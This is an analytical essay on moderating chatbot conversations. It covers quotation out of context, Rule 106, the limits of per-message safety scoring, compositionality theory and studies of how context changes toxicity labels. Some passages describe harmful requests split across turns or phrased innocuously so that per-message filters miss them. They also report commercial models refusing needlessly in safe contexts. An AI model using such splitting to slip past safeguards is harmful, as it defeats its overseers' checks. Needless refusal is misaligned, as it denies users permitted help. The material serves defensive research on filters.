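After eight rounds of practice, two journalism students reached an agreement score of 0.93 on 200 articles, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Of the 1,600 quotations in the final collection, 814 had changed meaning. Software did less well. The best detector that Song and colleagues tested reached an F1 score of 0.77 out of 1. The researchers excluded headlines that matched the body word for word, because ordinary text search can find those. We can therefore learn little from the study about cases like Gore's, where the quotation is exact and the distortion comes entirely from what was left out.

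The test is harder to apply when the full passage is unclear. In 1999 Gore told CNN that he "took the initiative in creating the Internet", and opponents turned this into a claim to have invented it. Walton and Macagno think he meant that he had promoted the project in Congress, though they concede that the phrasing was ambiguous. A fair quoter would have kept the ambiguity, but his opponents presented one possible implication as something he had asserted.

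### First impressions and the restored quotation

In work published in 2005, the communication researcher Matthew McGlone found that contextomy can mislead readers even after they have seen the original context. A distorted quotation gives them a false impression of what the source intended, and that impression can linger and affect how they read the full passage.

It isn't clear how general this is. Psychologists have often found that misinformation about events keeps influencing people after a retraction, but the evidence on impressions of people is mixed. One series of four experiments found no lasting effect, although repeatedly asking participants for ratings may have hidden one. Still, McGlone's finding suggests a simple precaution for companies whose staff review flagged messages: showing the reviewer the conversation first and the flagged line second.

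### The rule of completeness

American courts address the same problem with Federal Rule of Evidence 106. When one side introduces all or part of a statement, the other side can insist that the court immediately hear the rest, or a separate statement, if fairness calls for considering them together. The current text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, allows this even over a hearsay objection.

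Suppose a suspect told the police, "The gun was mine, but I sold it in March." If the prosecutor introduces only the first four words, the defence can insist that the jury hear the rest immediately. The drafters of the original rule reasoned in the 1970s that a statement taken out of context can mislead, and that correcting it later in the trial may not work. McGlone's results, three decades later, give some support to the second reason.

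The hearsay provision is new. Hearsay is, roughly, an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that the statement is true, and judges generally exclude it. A party's own words are an exception when the opponent offers them, so a prosecutor could introduce the damaging half of a suspect's statement and then object to the other half as hearsay. Courts disagreed about whether Rule 106 overrode that objection.

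Prompted by Judge Paul Grimm, the federal advisory committee on evidence discussed changes for four years and unanimously approved a draft for public comment in 2021, according to its report (reprinted by the Colorado Judicial Branch, 2025). The amendment took effect on December 1, 2023. It settled the hearsay question and extended the rule, which had covered only written and recorded statements, to unrecorded spoken ones. Team Evidence's *2023 Amendment*, a supplement to a law school casebook, suggests that the change may not have been strictly necessary but welcomes the end of the confusion.

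The rule's limits are useful for thinking about chat logs. The suspect can't have the whole police interview read out, because any added material must be needed for fairness. Erin Antrim, a law student working for a federal judge, explains that a party who wants to add an unrecorded remark must still have admissible evidence that someone made it. In a chat system, the log already shows what the user wrote, although it can't show that what they wrote was true.

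### Does the norm apply to a filter?

One can argue that an operator who relies on isolated scoring is doing something like what Gore's opponents did:

1. When an operator blocks a message as a violation or suspends its author, the operator attributes something to that person, such as asking for help with a crime.
2. What the person was asking for, joking about or quoting may depend on the co-text.
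3. Isolated scoring leaves out the co-text, although the chat system has usually stored it.
4. Anyone who attributes something to a person on the basis of an excerpt should check the rest, if it is at hand and might change the attribution.
5. An operator who acts against people on isolated scores alone is therefore treating them unfairly.

The obvious objection is that a filter estimates risk and does not report what anyone said, so flagging a harmless message does not amount to accusing its sender. If 8% of the people who send a certain message want to do harm, a score of 8% is correct for that message, even when a particular sender turns out to be a novelist.

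I think this defeats the argument when a score is used in some ways but not in others. If a high score only sends the message to a slower classifier, no one has attributed anything to the user. But if the operator tells the user that she has broken the rules, closes her account or passes the line to a colleague as evidence, the operator has attributed something to her. The score may have started as an estimate, but the operator is now using it as a finding about a person.

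Two sets of risk estimates can both be correct, yet one can be much more useful to act on. Suppose 1,000 users send the same message and 80 of them want to do harm. A filter that reads only the message can do no better than give each user a risk of 8%. If the operator blocks anyone with a risk of at least 50%, it misses all 80. Suppose the earlier turns pick out 100 users, of whom 70 want to do harm, leaving 10 among the other 900. A filter that makes good use of those turns can assign risks of 70% and about 1%. At the same threshold, the operator blocks the 100 users, including 70 of the 80 who want to do harm.

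The comparison with quotation is imperfect in other ways. A dishonest quoter has normally read the whole passage and chosen what to cut. A filter that is given only one message never received the rest, so any fault looks more like carelessness than deceit, and it belongs to whoever decided what text to send. The user is also worse off than the opposing party in court, who can demand the missing part at once under Rule 106. A user whose message is blocked may have no way to point to the turn that explains it.

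The norm against quoting out of context also mainly protects the speaker. The cook can fairly complain if the filter blocks a question about salt, but the man with the coffee can hardly complain that the filter ignored his earlier confession. In his case, the reason to read the surrounding text is to protect his colleague rather than to be fair to him.

### Posts that quote hate speech in order to rebut it

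The argument assumes that a classifier will make good use of the text it gets. Research on counterspeech, which people post to oppose hateful or misleading claims, gives some reason to doubt this. A sentence such as "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" contains both a hateful phrase and the words that reject it, so a classifier that reads the post has all the context it needs.

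In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues tested how well language models and older classifiers handle such posts (NLP is natural language processing, the computer analysis of text). They used pairs of a harmful statement and a reply to it. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by the statement and the reply averaged 3.4 words. When they asked GPT-4 whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language, it mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation.

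They then tested the classifiers on the task that matters to a website, detecting hate speech or misinformation. Using its toxicity score, Perspective, a widely used tool for scoring online comments, wrongly flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% of those replies and 10% of the replies to misinformation. The figures for hate speech have wide margins of error, about five percentage points either way for GPT-4.

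Misreading mentions as uses and wrongly flagging replies seem to be connected. GPT-4 flagged 16% of the replies whose mentions it had misread as uses, and under 5% of those it had read correctly. Its error rate also varied by topic. It wrongly flagged 12% of replies to hatred of Jews but only about 1% of replies to hatred of women, and it was especially likely to flag replies about COVID vaccines as misinformation.

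Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 10% of those without, even though quotation marks are the standard sign that words belong to someone else. Gligorić and colleagues had expected this difference because people who quote word for word tend to repeat harsher language. Few replies contained quotation marks, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

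A better prompt removed many of the errors. The researchers explained the distinction to GPT-4, told it that mentioning harmful language doesn't make a text harmful, gave it examples and asked it to reason step by step.

| GPT-4's task | Counterspeech wrongly flagged, before and after | Harmful statements caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 8.9% → 1.6% | 80.0% → 77.6% |
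| Detecting misinformation | 10.2% → 4.2% | 92.0% → 89.6% |

The new prompt lowered recall by a little over two percentage points on each task, which seems worthwhile on a site with a lot of counterspeech. GPT-4 is an old model, and these error rates may not hold for current ones. The researchers also warn that people can disguise abuse as counterspeech, so a filter that excused anything in quotation marks would be easy to evade.

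## Why separate scores may not settle whether a conversation is harmful

An operator who scores each message in isolation can combine the scores afterwards, but this cannot always recover the information that isolated scoring leaves out.

### Two conversations with the same scores

Let *s*(*u*) be the score a classifier gives message *u* on its own, and let *g* be a rule that turns a list of scores into a verdict on the conversation. One user writes that her neighbours keep cash at home and are away until Sunday. She then asks how to open a sash window from outside, and whether that makes much noise. Another user writes that he has locked himself out and the baby is asleep upstairs, then asks the same two questions in the same words.

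Suppose the classifier scores the messages 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 in both conversations. The two questions must get the same scores in both, and neither opening remark looks alarming by itself. But most readers would call the first conversation harmful and the second harmless.

Three common rules for combining the scores give these results:

- The maximum is 0.2 in both conversations.
- The sum is 0.4 in both.
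- The combined probability is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.352 in both. This is the chance that at least one message is harmful, if each score is a probability and the three are independent.

Each rule flags both users or neither, wherever the operator sets the threshold. Giving more weight to later messages or using a neural network trained on a million conversations would not help, because the rule would still receive the same three scores in the same order for both users. A randomized rule would be equally likely to flag either user.

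This example applies the substitution test for compositionality to harm instead of meaning, and harm fails it. The two opening remarks both score 0.1, so they count as synonyms here. Swapping one for the other changes whether the conversation is harmful, so harm is not a function of the scores. If two conversations have matching scores but different labels, and they differ in several messages, replacing those messages one at a time must change the label at least once.

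### What the argument assumes

The argument applies only if *g* receives nothing but the scores. Some real rules come close to this. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, studied software that sits between an application and a language model and has to decide without running another model. He proved that a weighted average can never exceed the highest score, so twenty messages that each score 0.5 will never reach a threshold of 0.7. His formula starts from the highest score and adds at most 0.45, depending on what share of the messages matched a suspicious pattern. It also adds bonuses for signs such as a variety of patterns. Without the bonuses, it gives 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65 for both window conversations.

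Corll's formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of about 10,000 harmless conversations. He had built nearly all the attacks from sentences with recognisably suspicious phrasing. In two other collections, where the attackers used innocuous wording, neither his formula nor the weighted average caught any attacks.

The argument also assumes that each score depends on one message alone, so it does not apply to a classifier that reads the earlier turns before scoring the latest one, as Llama Guard 4 can. Such a classifier might score the window question 0.9 after the remark about cash and 0.1 after the remark about the baby. Even the maximum score would then distinguish the two users.

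The assumption that the scores match exactly is harder to defend. Many classifiers return several decimal places, so one opening remark might score 0.1032 and the other 0.1047, and a rule could in principle use that difference to tell the conversations apart. This would work reliably only if such tiny differences tended to go with harm across conversations, and there is little reason to expect that when each message is scored without the rest of the conversation. Coarser labels make ties unavoidable. A classifier with three labels, such as Qwen3Guard, can give a three-message conversation only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 different combinations of labels.

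To rule out every way *g* of combining the scores, one needs a harmful conversation and a harmless one with the same scores. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines a class of harmful conversations in which every turn scores below the threshold, although a system that tracked the history could detect the harm. This condition is weaker, because the maximum score would miss such a conversation but the sum might still catch it if harmless conversations have even lower scores.

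Test sets can also make a rule for combining scores look better than it is. Mishra and colleagues point out that in the version of the CoSafe collection they used, every harmful conversation had three user messages and every harmless one had a single message, so counting messages separated them perfectly. A rule that added up scores would benefit from the same difference in length. All 1,200 conversations in their own benchmark have eight user messages, and the harmless ones match the harmful ones in topic.

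The combined probability also assumes that scores within a conversation are independent, which they probably are not. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined chatbot replies for psychological risk factors. A factor detected in one reply was more likely than usual to appear in the next, and different factors appeared in the same reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as their overall rates would predict. But however the three messages depend on each other, the chance that at least one is harmful must lie between the highest score, 0.2, and the sum, 0.4. A better estimate within that range would still be the same for both users if it used only their scores.

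None of this shows how often such pairs occur. If they are rare, separate scores may work well enough, and some evidence suggests that they sometimes do. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), researchers used a language model to score mental-health conversations both as a whole and one exchange at a time. The average of the separate scores closely tracked the score for the whole conversation. But each exchange included the chatbot's reply as well as the user's message, which gave the model more information than a lone message would. The researchers acknowledge that separate scores cannot show how earlier turns change the interpretation of an exchange.

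### Zadrozny's theorem and the richer record

One objection is that a single number records too little about a message. A classifier could also record the topic, the people mentioned and the apparent purpose. The remarks about the cash and the baby would then have different records, and *g* could distinguish between them. At the extreme, the record could be the message itself, so different messages would always have different records.

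Semanticists have had much the same argument about meaning. Wlodek Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994), proved that any assignment of meanings can be recast as a compositional one. Let *m*(*s*) be the ordinary meaning of an expression *s*, and let *s*·*t* be *s* followed by *t*. There is always a set of richer meanings *μ* such that

*μ*(*s*·*t*) = *μ*(*s*)(*μ*(*t*)) and *μ*(*s*)(*s*) = *m*(*s*).

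Each new meaning is a function, like a lookup table. By the first equation, the new meaning of "high seas" is found by looking up the new meaning of "seas" in the table for "high". By the second, each expression's table also has an entry for the expression itself, which gives its ordinary meaning, so the ordinary meanings are kept. In Zadrozny's example, the table for "high" gives a wall that is high for "wall" and the open sea for "seas". The idiom becomes compositional because he wrote the exception into the meaning of "high". Since a word can follow itself, a table may have to contain itself, so he used a version of set theory that allows this.

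Zadrozny concluded that the standard definition of compositionality is formally vacuous. One could even give the letters of the alphabet meanings that determine the meaning of every sentence. He suggested limiting the kinds of function that may combine meanings, but left open what the limits should be. In a later paper, *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, he proposed defining compositional semantics as the simplest semantics that obeys the principle.

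Dag Westerståhl objected in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality* (1998) that a much simpler trick has the same effect as Zadrozny's theorem. The trick replaces each meaning with a pair consisting of the expression and its meaning. No two expressions then have the same value, so the substitution test cannot fail. We learn nothing about the original meanings from this, and he thinks we learn no more from Zadrozny's theorem. If "sofa" and "couch" had the same meaning, but swapping them changed the meaning of a sentence, simply assigning them different meanings would remove the problem without explaining why the sentence's meaning changed.

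Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, replied that the separation isn't arbitrary, because any compositional theory has to give different values to two expressions that are not interchangeable in every sentence. They also proved that a version of Zadrozny's construction gives the same value to expressions that are interchangeable everywhere. In their view, insisting that ordinary synonyms share a value adds a requirement that isn't in the definition of compositionality.

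Westerståhl points out in *Questions about Compositionality* that compositionality is a weak requirement in general, but once someone has fixed the meanings, whether they satisfy it is a definite question. A filter operator who keeps only isolated scores has fixed the values, and the window conversations show that those values can fail the requirement. Recording more detail may repair the system, but it doesn't show that the isolated scores were enough.

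### What a summary of each message must keep

Sometimes a small addition is enough. Zadrozny considered a grammar that builds numerals by putting a digit in front of an existing numeral. It allows leading zeros, so "7" and "07" both have the value 7. Putting a 1 in front of each gives 17 and 107. No rule can produce both results from the value alone, but recording the numeral's length as well is enough. The new value is the digit times 10 to the power of the old length, plus the old value, and the new length is the old length plus one.

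Westerståhl describes a general answer that the logician Wilfrid Hodges based on Frege's context principle. In Hodges's scheme, two expressions have the same value only if replacing one with the other never changes the meaning of any sentence that contains it. By the same rule, two chat messages can safely share a record only if swapping one for the other would never change whether a conversation is harmful.

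Requiring two requests to be interchangeable in every conversation is a strict standard. If a user has already said that "cake" means "bomb", "How do I make a cake?" is not interchangeable with "How do I make a gateau?" Quotation causes a similar problem. Westerståhl shows that if a language can quote its own sentences and describe their wording, its sentence meanings can be compositional only if no two sentences mean the same thing.

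A record that worked in every possible conversation would therefore have to preserve nearly the exact words. The rule *g* would then have to evaluate those words together, which would make it a conversation monitor. Shorter records would lead to some errors, and which errors are tolerable depends on how the harm arises.

### Three ways a conversation can be harmful

Sometimes one message is harmful by itself, as when a user asks how to poison a colleague without getting caught. Scoring each message separately can catch this, and it is sensible to use the highest score for the whole conversation, because no number of harmless messages around the request would make it acceptable.

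Sometimes a message is harmful only because of what came before it, as when "How much would be enough?" follows the threat to the colleague. The system must then either read the earlier turns when it scores the question or keep a record of whatever the question might refer to.

Sometimes requests are harmful only as a set. Suppose a user wants to identify an anonymous blogger and has an assistant search her posts for one detail at a time. The answers show that she lives in a particular town, works there as a nurse, qualified in 2009 and has twins. The town has 40,000 people, 400 of whom are nurses. Ten of those nurses qualified in 2009, and only one of the ten has twins. Each answer fits many people, but together they fit only her. The user's questions are all explicit, and none depends on an earlier one for its meaning.

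Reordering the messages helps distinguish a message that depends on earlier ones from a set that is harmful as a whole. "How much would be enough?" is not a request about poison if it comes before any mention of poison. The four facts about the blogger together identify her in any order, so no particular question is the harmful one.

Some recent test materials draw similar distinctions. The scoring guide in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) gives −3 to a reply that is extremely harmful in itself and −2 to one that has no harmful vocabulary but conveys harmful content within the full conversation. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) includes 100 four-turn test conversations, ten for each of ten ways earlier turns can affect risk. In one group, a later pronoun refers to risky content, and in another, the user spreads fragments over several turns. In a third,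 a change in someone's consent or authority alters an earlier judgement, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the three cases. The researchers designed all 100 conversations to require the earlier turns, so the set can't be used to estimate how common such conversations are.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two AI agents that cannot reach a forbidden goal separately may be able to reach it together, because the goal requires capabilities from each. He also defines minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if any one item is removed. The four facts about the blogger are roughly such a set, since ten candidates remain if the fact about the twins is left out. Spera admits that his counterexample is deliberately minimal and that people in computer security have studied the phenomenon for decades. His theorem shows that the problem can occur, but not that it is common.

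### Classification by compilation

American secrecy rules have long covered harm that arises only when pieces of information are combined. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the normal standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. The Federation of American Scientists noted the same wording in an earlier order, 13292, when the Chief of Naval Operations told Navy classifiers to pay more attention to such compilations.

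Not every specialist accepts the idea. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, first published as an article in 1992 under an older order, Arvin Quist argued that officials should not classify a compilation if the compiler has added nothing of substance, because an adversary could assemble the same unclassified items independently. He also reasoned that if releasing each item does no damage, releasing all of them does none either, however many there are.

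The arithmetic is correct only if the total damage equals the sum of the damage from each item. An operator who sums the scores of separate messages makes the same assumption. The assumption fails for the blogger, because each fact alone may do her no harm while the four together expose her. Quist's point about the adversary is harder to answer. If the pieces are freely available, keeping the finished compilation secret may achieve little.

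His solution was to protect at least one of the pieces. The US Department of Energy has a rule, sometimes called the keystone principle, that nobody may divide classified information so that every part is unclassified. On this view, if a set of harmless-looking items reveals a secret, at least one of them should have been classified.

Quist distinguishes compilation from association, in which an item that is unclassified by itself may become classified when a document connects it to something else, such as a secret project. Association is closer to the case of a message that becomes harmful because of an earlier one. The 2009 order separates the two less clearly, since it requires a compilation to reveal an additional "association or relationship".

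It can also be unclear how large a set must be to matter. Quist repeats a puzzle about 500 missile silos, in which one silo's location is unclassified but the full list of locations is classified. Nobody had said how to classify a list of 23, or of 499. The order sets no threshold either, so an official has to judge what each partial list reveals.

A 1982 court case raised the problem of separate requests. A newspaper reporter had asked the US Army for the readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. An Army regulation at the time said the ratings for a single unit were unclassified. A district court ordered the Army to release all the ratings, partly because different people could have requested them one unit at a time. The Army answered that it would have noticed such an attempt early and refused. An appeals court sided with the Army, which had by then changed its regulation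 to classify each unit's ratings.

A chatbot operator has the same two options. It can track what the assistant has already revealed and refuse to complete a dangerous set, as the Army said it would have done, or it can treat one essential piece as harmful by itself. Scoring requests separately could then catch a request for that piece, but the assistant would also refuse everyone who wanted it for a harmless reason.

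## How often context changes the judgement of a single message

The window conversations show that earlier turns can change a verdict, but not how often they do. Most of the evidence on frequency comes from research on abusive online comments, in which people label comments with and without the preceding message. The usual label is "toxic", which roughly means rude or unreasonable enough to drive somebody out of a discussion.

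### 250 Wikipedia comments

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) took 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. One group of crowd workers read each comment alone. A separate group also read the discussion title and the comment being answered. Each group gave three ratings per comment, which the researchers averaged and rounded to a label of toxic or non-toxic.

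The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine comments (3.6%) were labelled toxic only with context, and four (1.6%) only without it. One of the nine included the words "Pigs Are People Too", which look harmless until one reads the parent comment, a question about a user who might be a lesbian. One of the four, "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?", seemed toxic alone, but the writer was asking how people might misread a picture of a flame on a gay pride emblem.

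The 5.2% rate is low partly because most of the comments were plainly harmless with or without context. The group without context called 11 comments toxic and the group with context called 16 toxic, but only seven comments were on both lists. If the second group was right, the first missed nine of the 16 toxic comments.

The study is too small to give much evidence of whether context makes comments seem more or less toxic. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report a statistically significant rise in toxicity with context, but if each of the 13 changes had been equally likely to go either way, nine or more would have gone upwards about 13% of the time. Their larger follow-up is better evidence of a rise. Workers labelled 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic without context, and 1.5% of another 10,000 toxic with it. Because the two sets contained different comments, the results don't show how many labels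 context would have changed.

### Tweets and news comments

When context changed how people judged a tweet, it usually made the tweet seem less abusive. For *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021), crowd workers labelled 8,018 tweets after reading the earlier tweets in the thread. About three months later, the same pool of workers labelled the tweets alone. Workers called 18% of the tweets abusive without context and 10% with it. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) reanalysed the data and found 1,070 tweets whose label changed with context, 81% of them to harmless.

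Swearing accounts for much of the difference. The correlation between profanity and an abusive label was 0.77 when workers saw only the tweet and 0.39 when they saw the thread. In one thread, a user said they planned to phone somebody and swear at them over an unanswered email. Another user jokingly played the person answering the phone and replied, with an expletive, "I'm hanging up now".

Menini and colleagues also found that tweets with more context were less likely to seem abusive. Workers who saw the thread called 12% of tweets with one earlier tweet abusive, and 6% of those with six or more. But tweets from the long threads also looked milder when shown alone, with 14% called abusive compared with 20% of those with one earlier tweet, so the extra context explains only part of the pattern.

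Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, studied 10,000 comments from news sites. An earlier project had collected ratings from people who didn't see the parent comment, so they recruited five new raters per comment who did. Each comment's score was the share of raters who found it toxic. With context, the score was lower for 24.3% of comments, higher for 9.6% and the same for 66.1%. When the researchers reduced the scores to yes-or-no labels, 94.7% of comments had the same label with and without context.

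Context greatly changed the ratings of a few comments. One reply accused somebody of "innate bigotry and racism", and 70% of the people who read it alone called it toxic. None of the raters who also saw the parent comment did, since the parent comment complained that foreigners had ruined their own country's environment and were coming to do the same here.

| Study | Material | Toxic or abusive without context | With context | Yes-or-no labels that changed |
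|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, small set | 250 Wikipedia comments | 4.4% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, large set | 20,000 Wikipedia comments, half in each condition | 0.6% | 1.5% | Unknown |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | 18% | 10% | 13% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 news comments | About 7% | About 1% | 5.3% |

The toxicity rates in the last row come from *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026), which counted a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters did. The rates imply that about 6% of the labels changed, slightly more than Xenos and colleagues found, probably because the cut-offs differed.

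### Changes that context did not cause

Labels can change even when raters see the same information. Suppose 30% of all possible raters would call a certain comment toxic. A majority of three random raters will then call it toxic 21.6% of the time, and two such panels will disagree 34% of the time (2 × 0.216 × 0.784). None of the three studies had a second panel relabel the comments under identical conditions, which would have shown how many labels change by chance.

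Anuchitanukul and colleagues tried to find out why the labels had changed. One of them read all 1,070 affected tweets and judged that 55% needed context. This reader attributed another 21% to mistakes by workers who saw the tweet alone, and 10% to mistakes by workers who saw the thread, which may have misled them. The remaining 14% were unclear. If these judgements are right, about 7% of all the tweets needed context, rather than the 13% whose labels changed. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that a count of changed labels can be nearly double the number of messages that need context.

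The score changes in the news study are an even less reliable measure of the effect of context. Xenos and colleagues say that ten people originally rated each comment. If one of the ten objected, the score was 10%, which the new panel of five could not produce, so the score had to change whatever the new raters thought. Yue reports that most comments in the wider collection had only four raters. This makes the problem worse, because four raters who disagree produce a score of 25%, 50% or 75%, and five raters can't match any of these. The yes-or-no labels are less affected by the difference in panel size.

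### Toxicity up on Wikipedia, down elsewhere

The literature is inconsistent about which way context moves people's judgements. Xenos and colleagues found a decrease in perceived toxicity and write that this agrees with the 2020 Wikipedia study, where they say raters perceived fewer posts as toxic when they saw the parent comment. But the 2020 paper reports an increase in both of its experiments. Four of the later paper's authors had worked on the earlier one, so the misdescription is presumably a slip. Menini and colleagues describe the Wikipedia result correctly and note that they found the opposite.

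The Wikipedia and Twitter results may conflict mostly because 18% of the tweets seemed abusive without context, while only 4.4% of the Wikipedia comments seemed toxic. Context therefore had many more tweets to change from abusive to harmless. The rates of change were fairly similar, given how few Wikipedia comments seemed toxic at first. With context, 9 of the 239 Wikipedia comments that had seemed harmless were judged toxic (3.8%), and about 3.1% of the tweets that had seemed harmless were judged abusive. In the other direction, 4 of the 11 Wikipedia comments that had seemed toxic were judged harmless (36%), as were about 59% of the tweets that had seemed abusive. Even at the Wikipedia rates, the number of abusive tweets would have fallen from 1,472 to about 1,180.

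The Wikipedia design may also have raised ratings. In early trials, workers who saw more of the discussion tended to ignore it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues therefore asked the group with context an extra question, whether the parent comment was less, more or equally toxic. The question made workers read the parent comment, but it may also have made them more alert to hostility.

Neither explanation fits the news comments. Only about 7% looked toxic alone, so at the Wikipedia rates the total should have risen slightly with context, but it fell to about 1%. The most likely reason is the change of raters. The new raters came from a different project and had a record of high accuracy. No comparison group of new raters judged the comments alone, so although some of the fall is probably due to context, the study doesn't show how much. Menini and colleagues drew both sets of labels from the same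 pool of workers, so their result is the best evidence that context can lower perceived abuse overall.

### Requests with a safe and an unsafe setting

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide to requests made to a chatbot than rude comments are. It takes 450 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that language models are generally expected to refuse, and adds two contexts to each, one meant to make it safe and one meant to make it unsafe. In an invented example, a request for a convincing phishing email might come from a company's security trainer or from someone who has just bought a list of pensioners' addresses. About 21 crowd workers judged each of the 900 combinations, and the context had a large effect on their judgements (*p* < 0.0001).

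The researchers based the contexts on contextual integrity, a theory from privacy research which holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on factors such as who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. The contexts therefore describe a situation rather than give earlier turns of a conversation. A model receives the description as co-text, but in a real conversation the user would have to claim to be a security trainer, and might be lying.

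CASE-Bench is therefore good evidence that people think roles and purposes matter, even when a request is explicit. It offers little evidence about other ways earlier turns affect a message's meaning, such as by establishing what "it" refers to. It also can't show how often context changes the verdict in ordinary use, because the researchers chose each pair of contexts to produce different verdicts.

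Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* results page shows how often seven language models agreed with the majority of the crowd workers, from 77.8% for GPT-4o to 89.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smaller, cheaper GPT-4o mini agreed more often than GPT-4o, at 81.0%. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

A model that ignored context would give the same verdict on both versions of a request. If people's verdicts differed for every pair, it would agree with them on exactly half the items. Its actual agreement would be higher because some pairs have matching labels. For instance, requests about crimes against children count as unsafe in every context, according to the project's code page, BriansIDP's *CASE-Bench*. Scores of 78% to 90% still suggest that the models made considerable use of the descriptions. Sun and colleagues found that mismatches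 with people's verdicts were especially notable for commercial models in the safe contexts, where excessive caution leads to needless refusals.

### Classifiers with the parent comment

If context changes people's labels, a classifier that reads it should do better. In practice the gains have been small and inconsistent.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of giving the parent comment to a classifier and found no reliable benefit. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Pasting the parent comment in front of the reply raised the AUC of Perspective, the comment-scoring tool, from 79% to 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers attributed this to the rarity of comments that depend on context. Each test set also contained only about 30 toxic comments, too few to detect anything but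 a large improvement.

Xenos and colleagues tested whether giving Perspective the parent comment made its toxicity scores more accurate. They compared its scores with the share of raters who found each comment toxic after reading the parent. Adding the parent made no visible difference to Perspective's average error over all 10,000 comments, but it clearly reduced the error among comments whose human scores had changed by at least 0.2 when raters saw the parent. The error was still higher for these comments than for others, probably because Perspective was trained on ratings from people who saw comments in isolation.

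Classifiers in the Twitter study did much worse with context than without it, but the comparison was unfair. Menini and colleagues tested the classifiers that read the thread against labels from workers who had also read it, and the other classifiers against labels from workers who hadn't. The second set of labels was easier to predict, because a classifier could get many of them right by looking for swear words.

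Newer models also seem to gain little from context. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, trained four multilingual models on about 7,400 English and Danish replies, once with the parent comment and once without. The best model reached an average F1 of 82.0% with the parent comment and 81.6% without it. This 0.4-point difference means little, since only around 1,500 replies were held back from training.

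That average covers three tasks, only one of which was hate speech detection. On the hateful replies, the parent comment raised the best model's F1 from 0.65 to 0.67, but the other three models got worse, one of them falling from 0.55 to 0.37. The most revealing task was deciding whether a reply agreed with its parent, because the parent comment is obviously relevant there. Yet adding it raised the best model's F1 only from 0.71 to 0.72. The reply's own wording must often be enough to tell ("Exactly!"), but a good reader would surely gain more from the parent comment. The small gains may therefore reflect how these models use context more than how much there is to learn from it.

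Large language models also have trouble using the parent comment. Yue tested seven of them on the news comments. Raters who had not seen the parent comment were 2.48 times as likely to judge a reply toxic if it answered a toxic comment. Among raters who had seen it, the ratio rose to 3.36. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the same replies, seeing the parent comment lowered its ratio from 1.46 to 1.24, and two other models showed a similar fall. One reason seems to be that a rude reply looks milder beside a rude comment.

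Haiku also tends to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. It flagged 12% of the harmless comments that didn't contain any form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more, whereas a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Replies deep in a thread use "you" more often, so Haiku overestimated how toxic they were. One might expect the parent comment to help, by showing that the writer was merely answering somebody. Instead, Haiku's excess rose from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points for each further level of reply. (Irrelevant text can also change verdicts, but a parent comment is hardly irrelevant.)

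Background notes have helped classifiers slightly more than parent comments have. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, had a language model write a short explanation of the people, events and hints in each tweet. F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.75 when a classifier processed the tweet and the explanation separately and then combined the results, but fell to 0.71 when the language model rewrote the tweet to include the explanation. Alloula and colleagues, whose notes on recent slang helped their safety judges, found no consistent benefit from notes on regional terms in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because most of the judges had already learned the terms. Notes, and presumably earlier turns, help when they give the classifier new information.

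### The argument from rarity

An operator could use these studies to argue that scoring messages in isolation keeps the filter simple and is worth a small loss of accuracy. Context changed only about 5% of labels in two of the collections, some of those changes were noise, and classifiers improved little when given the extra text. Reading the whole history also costs more and can cause errors, as in AWS's example, where an earlier question about bananas stopped a customer from booking a flight.

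This argument is reasonable for most users, but overall accuracy makes isolated scoring look better than it is. If we treat the labels from workers who read the whole thread as correct, workers who read the tweets alone gave the right label 87% of the time. But about six in ten of the tweets they called abusive were harmless, and they missed about a quarter of the abusive ones. Overall accuracy was still high because so many tweets were harmless either way.

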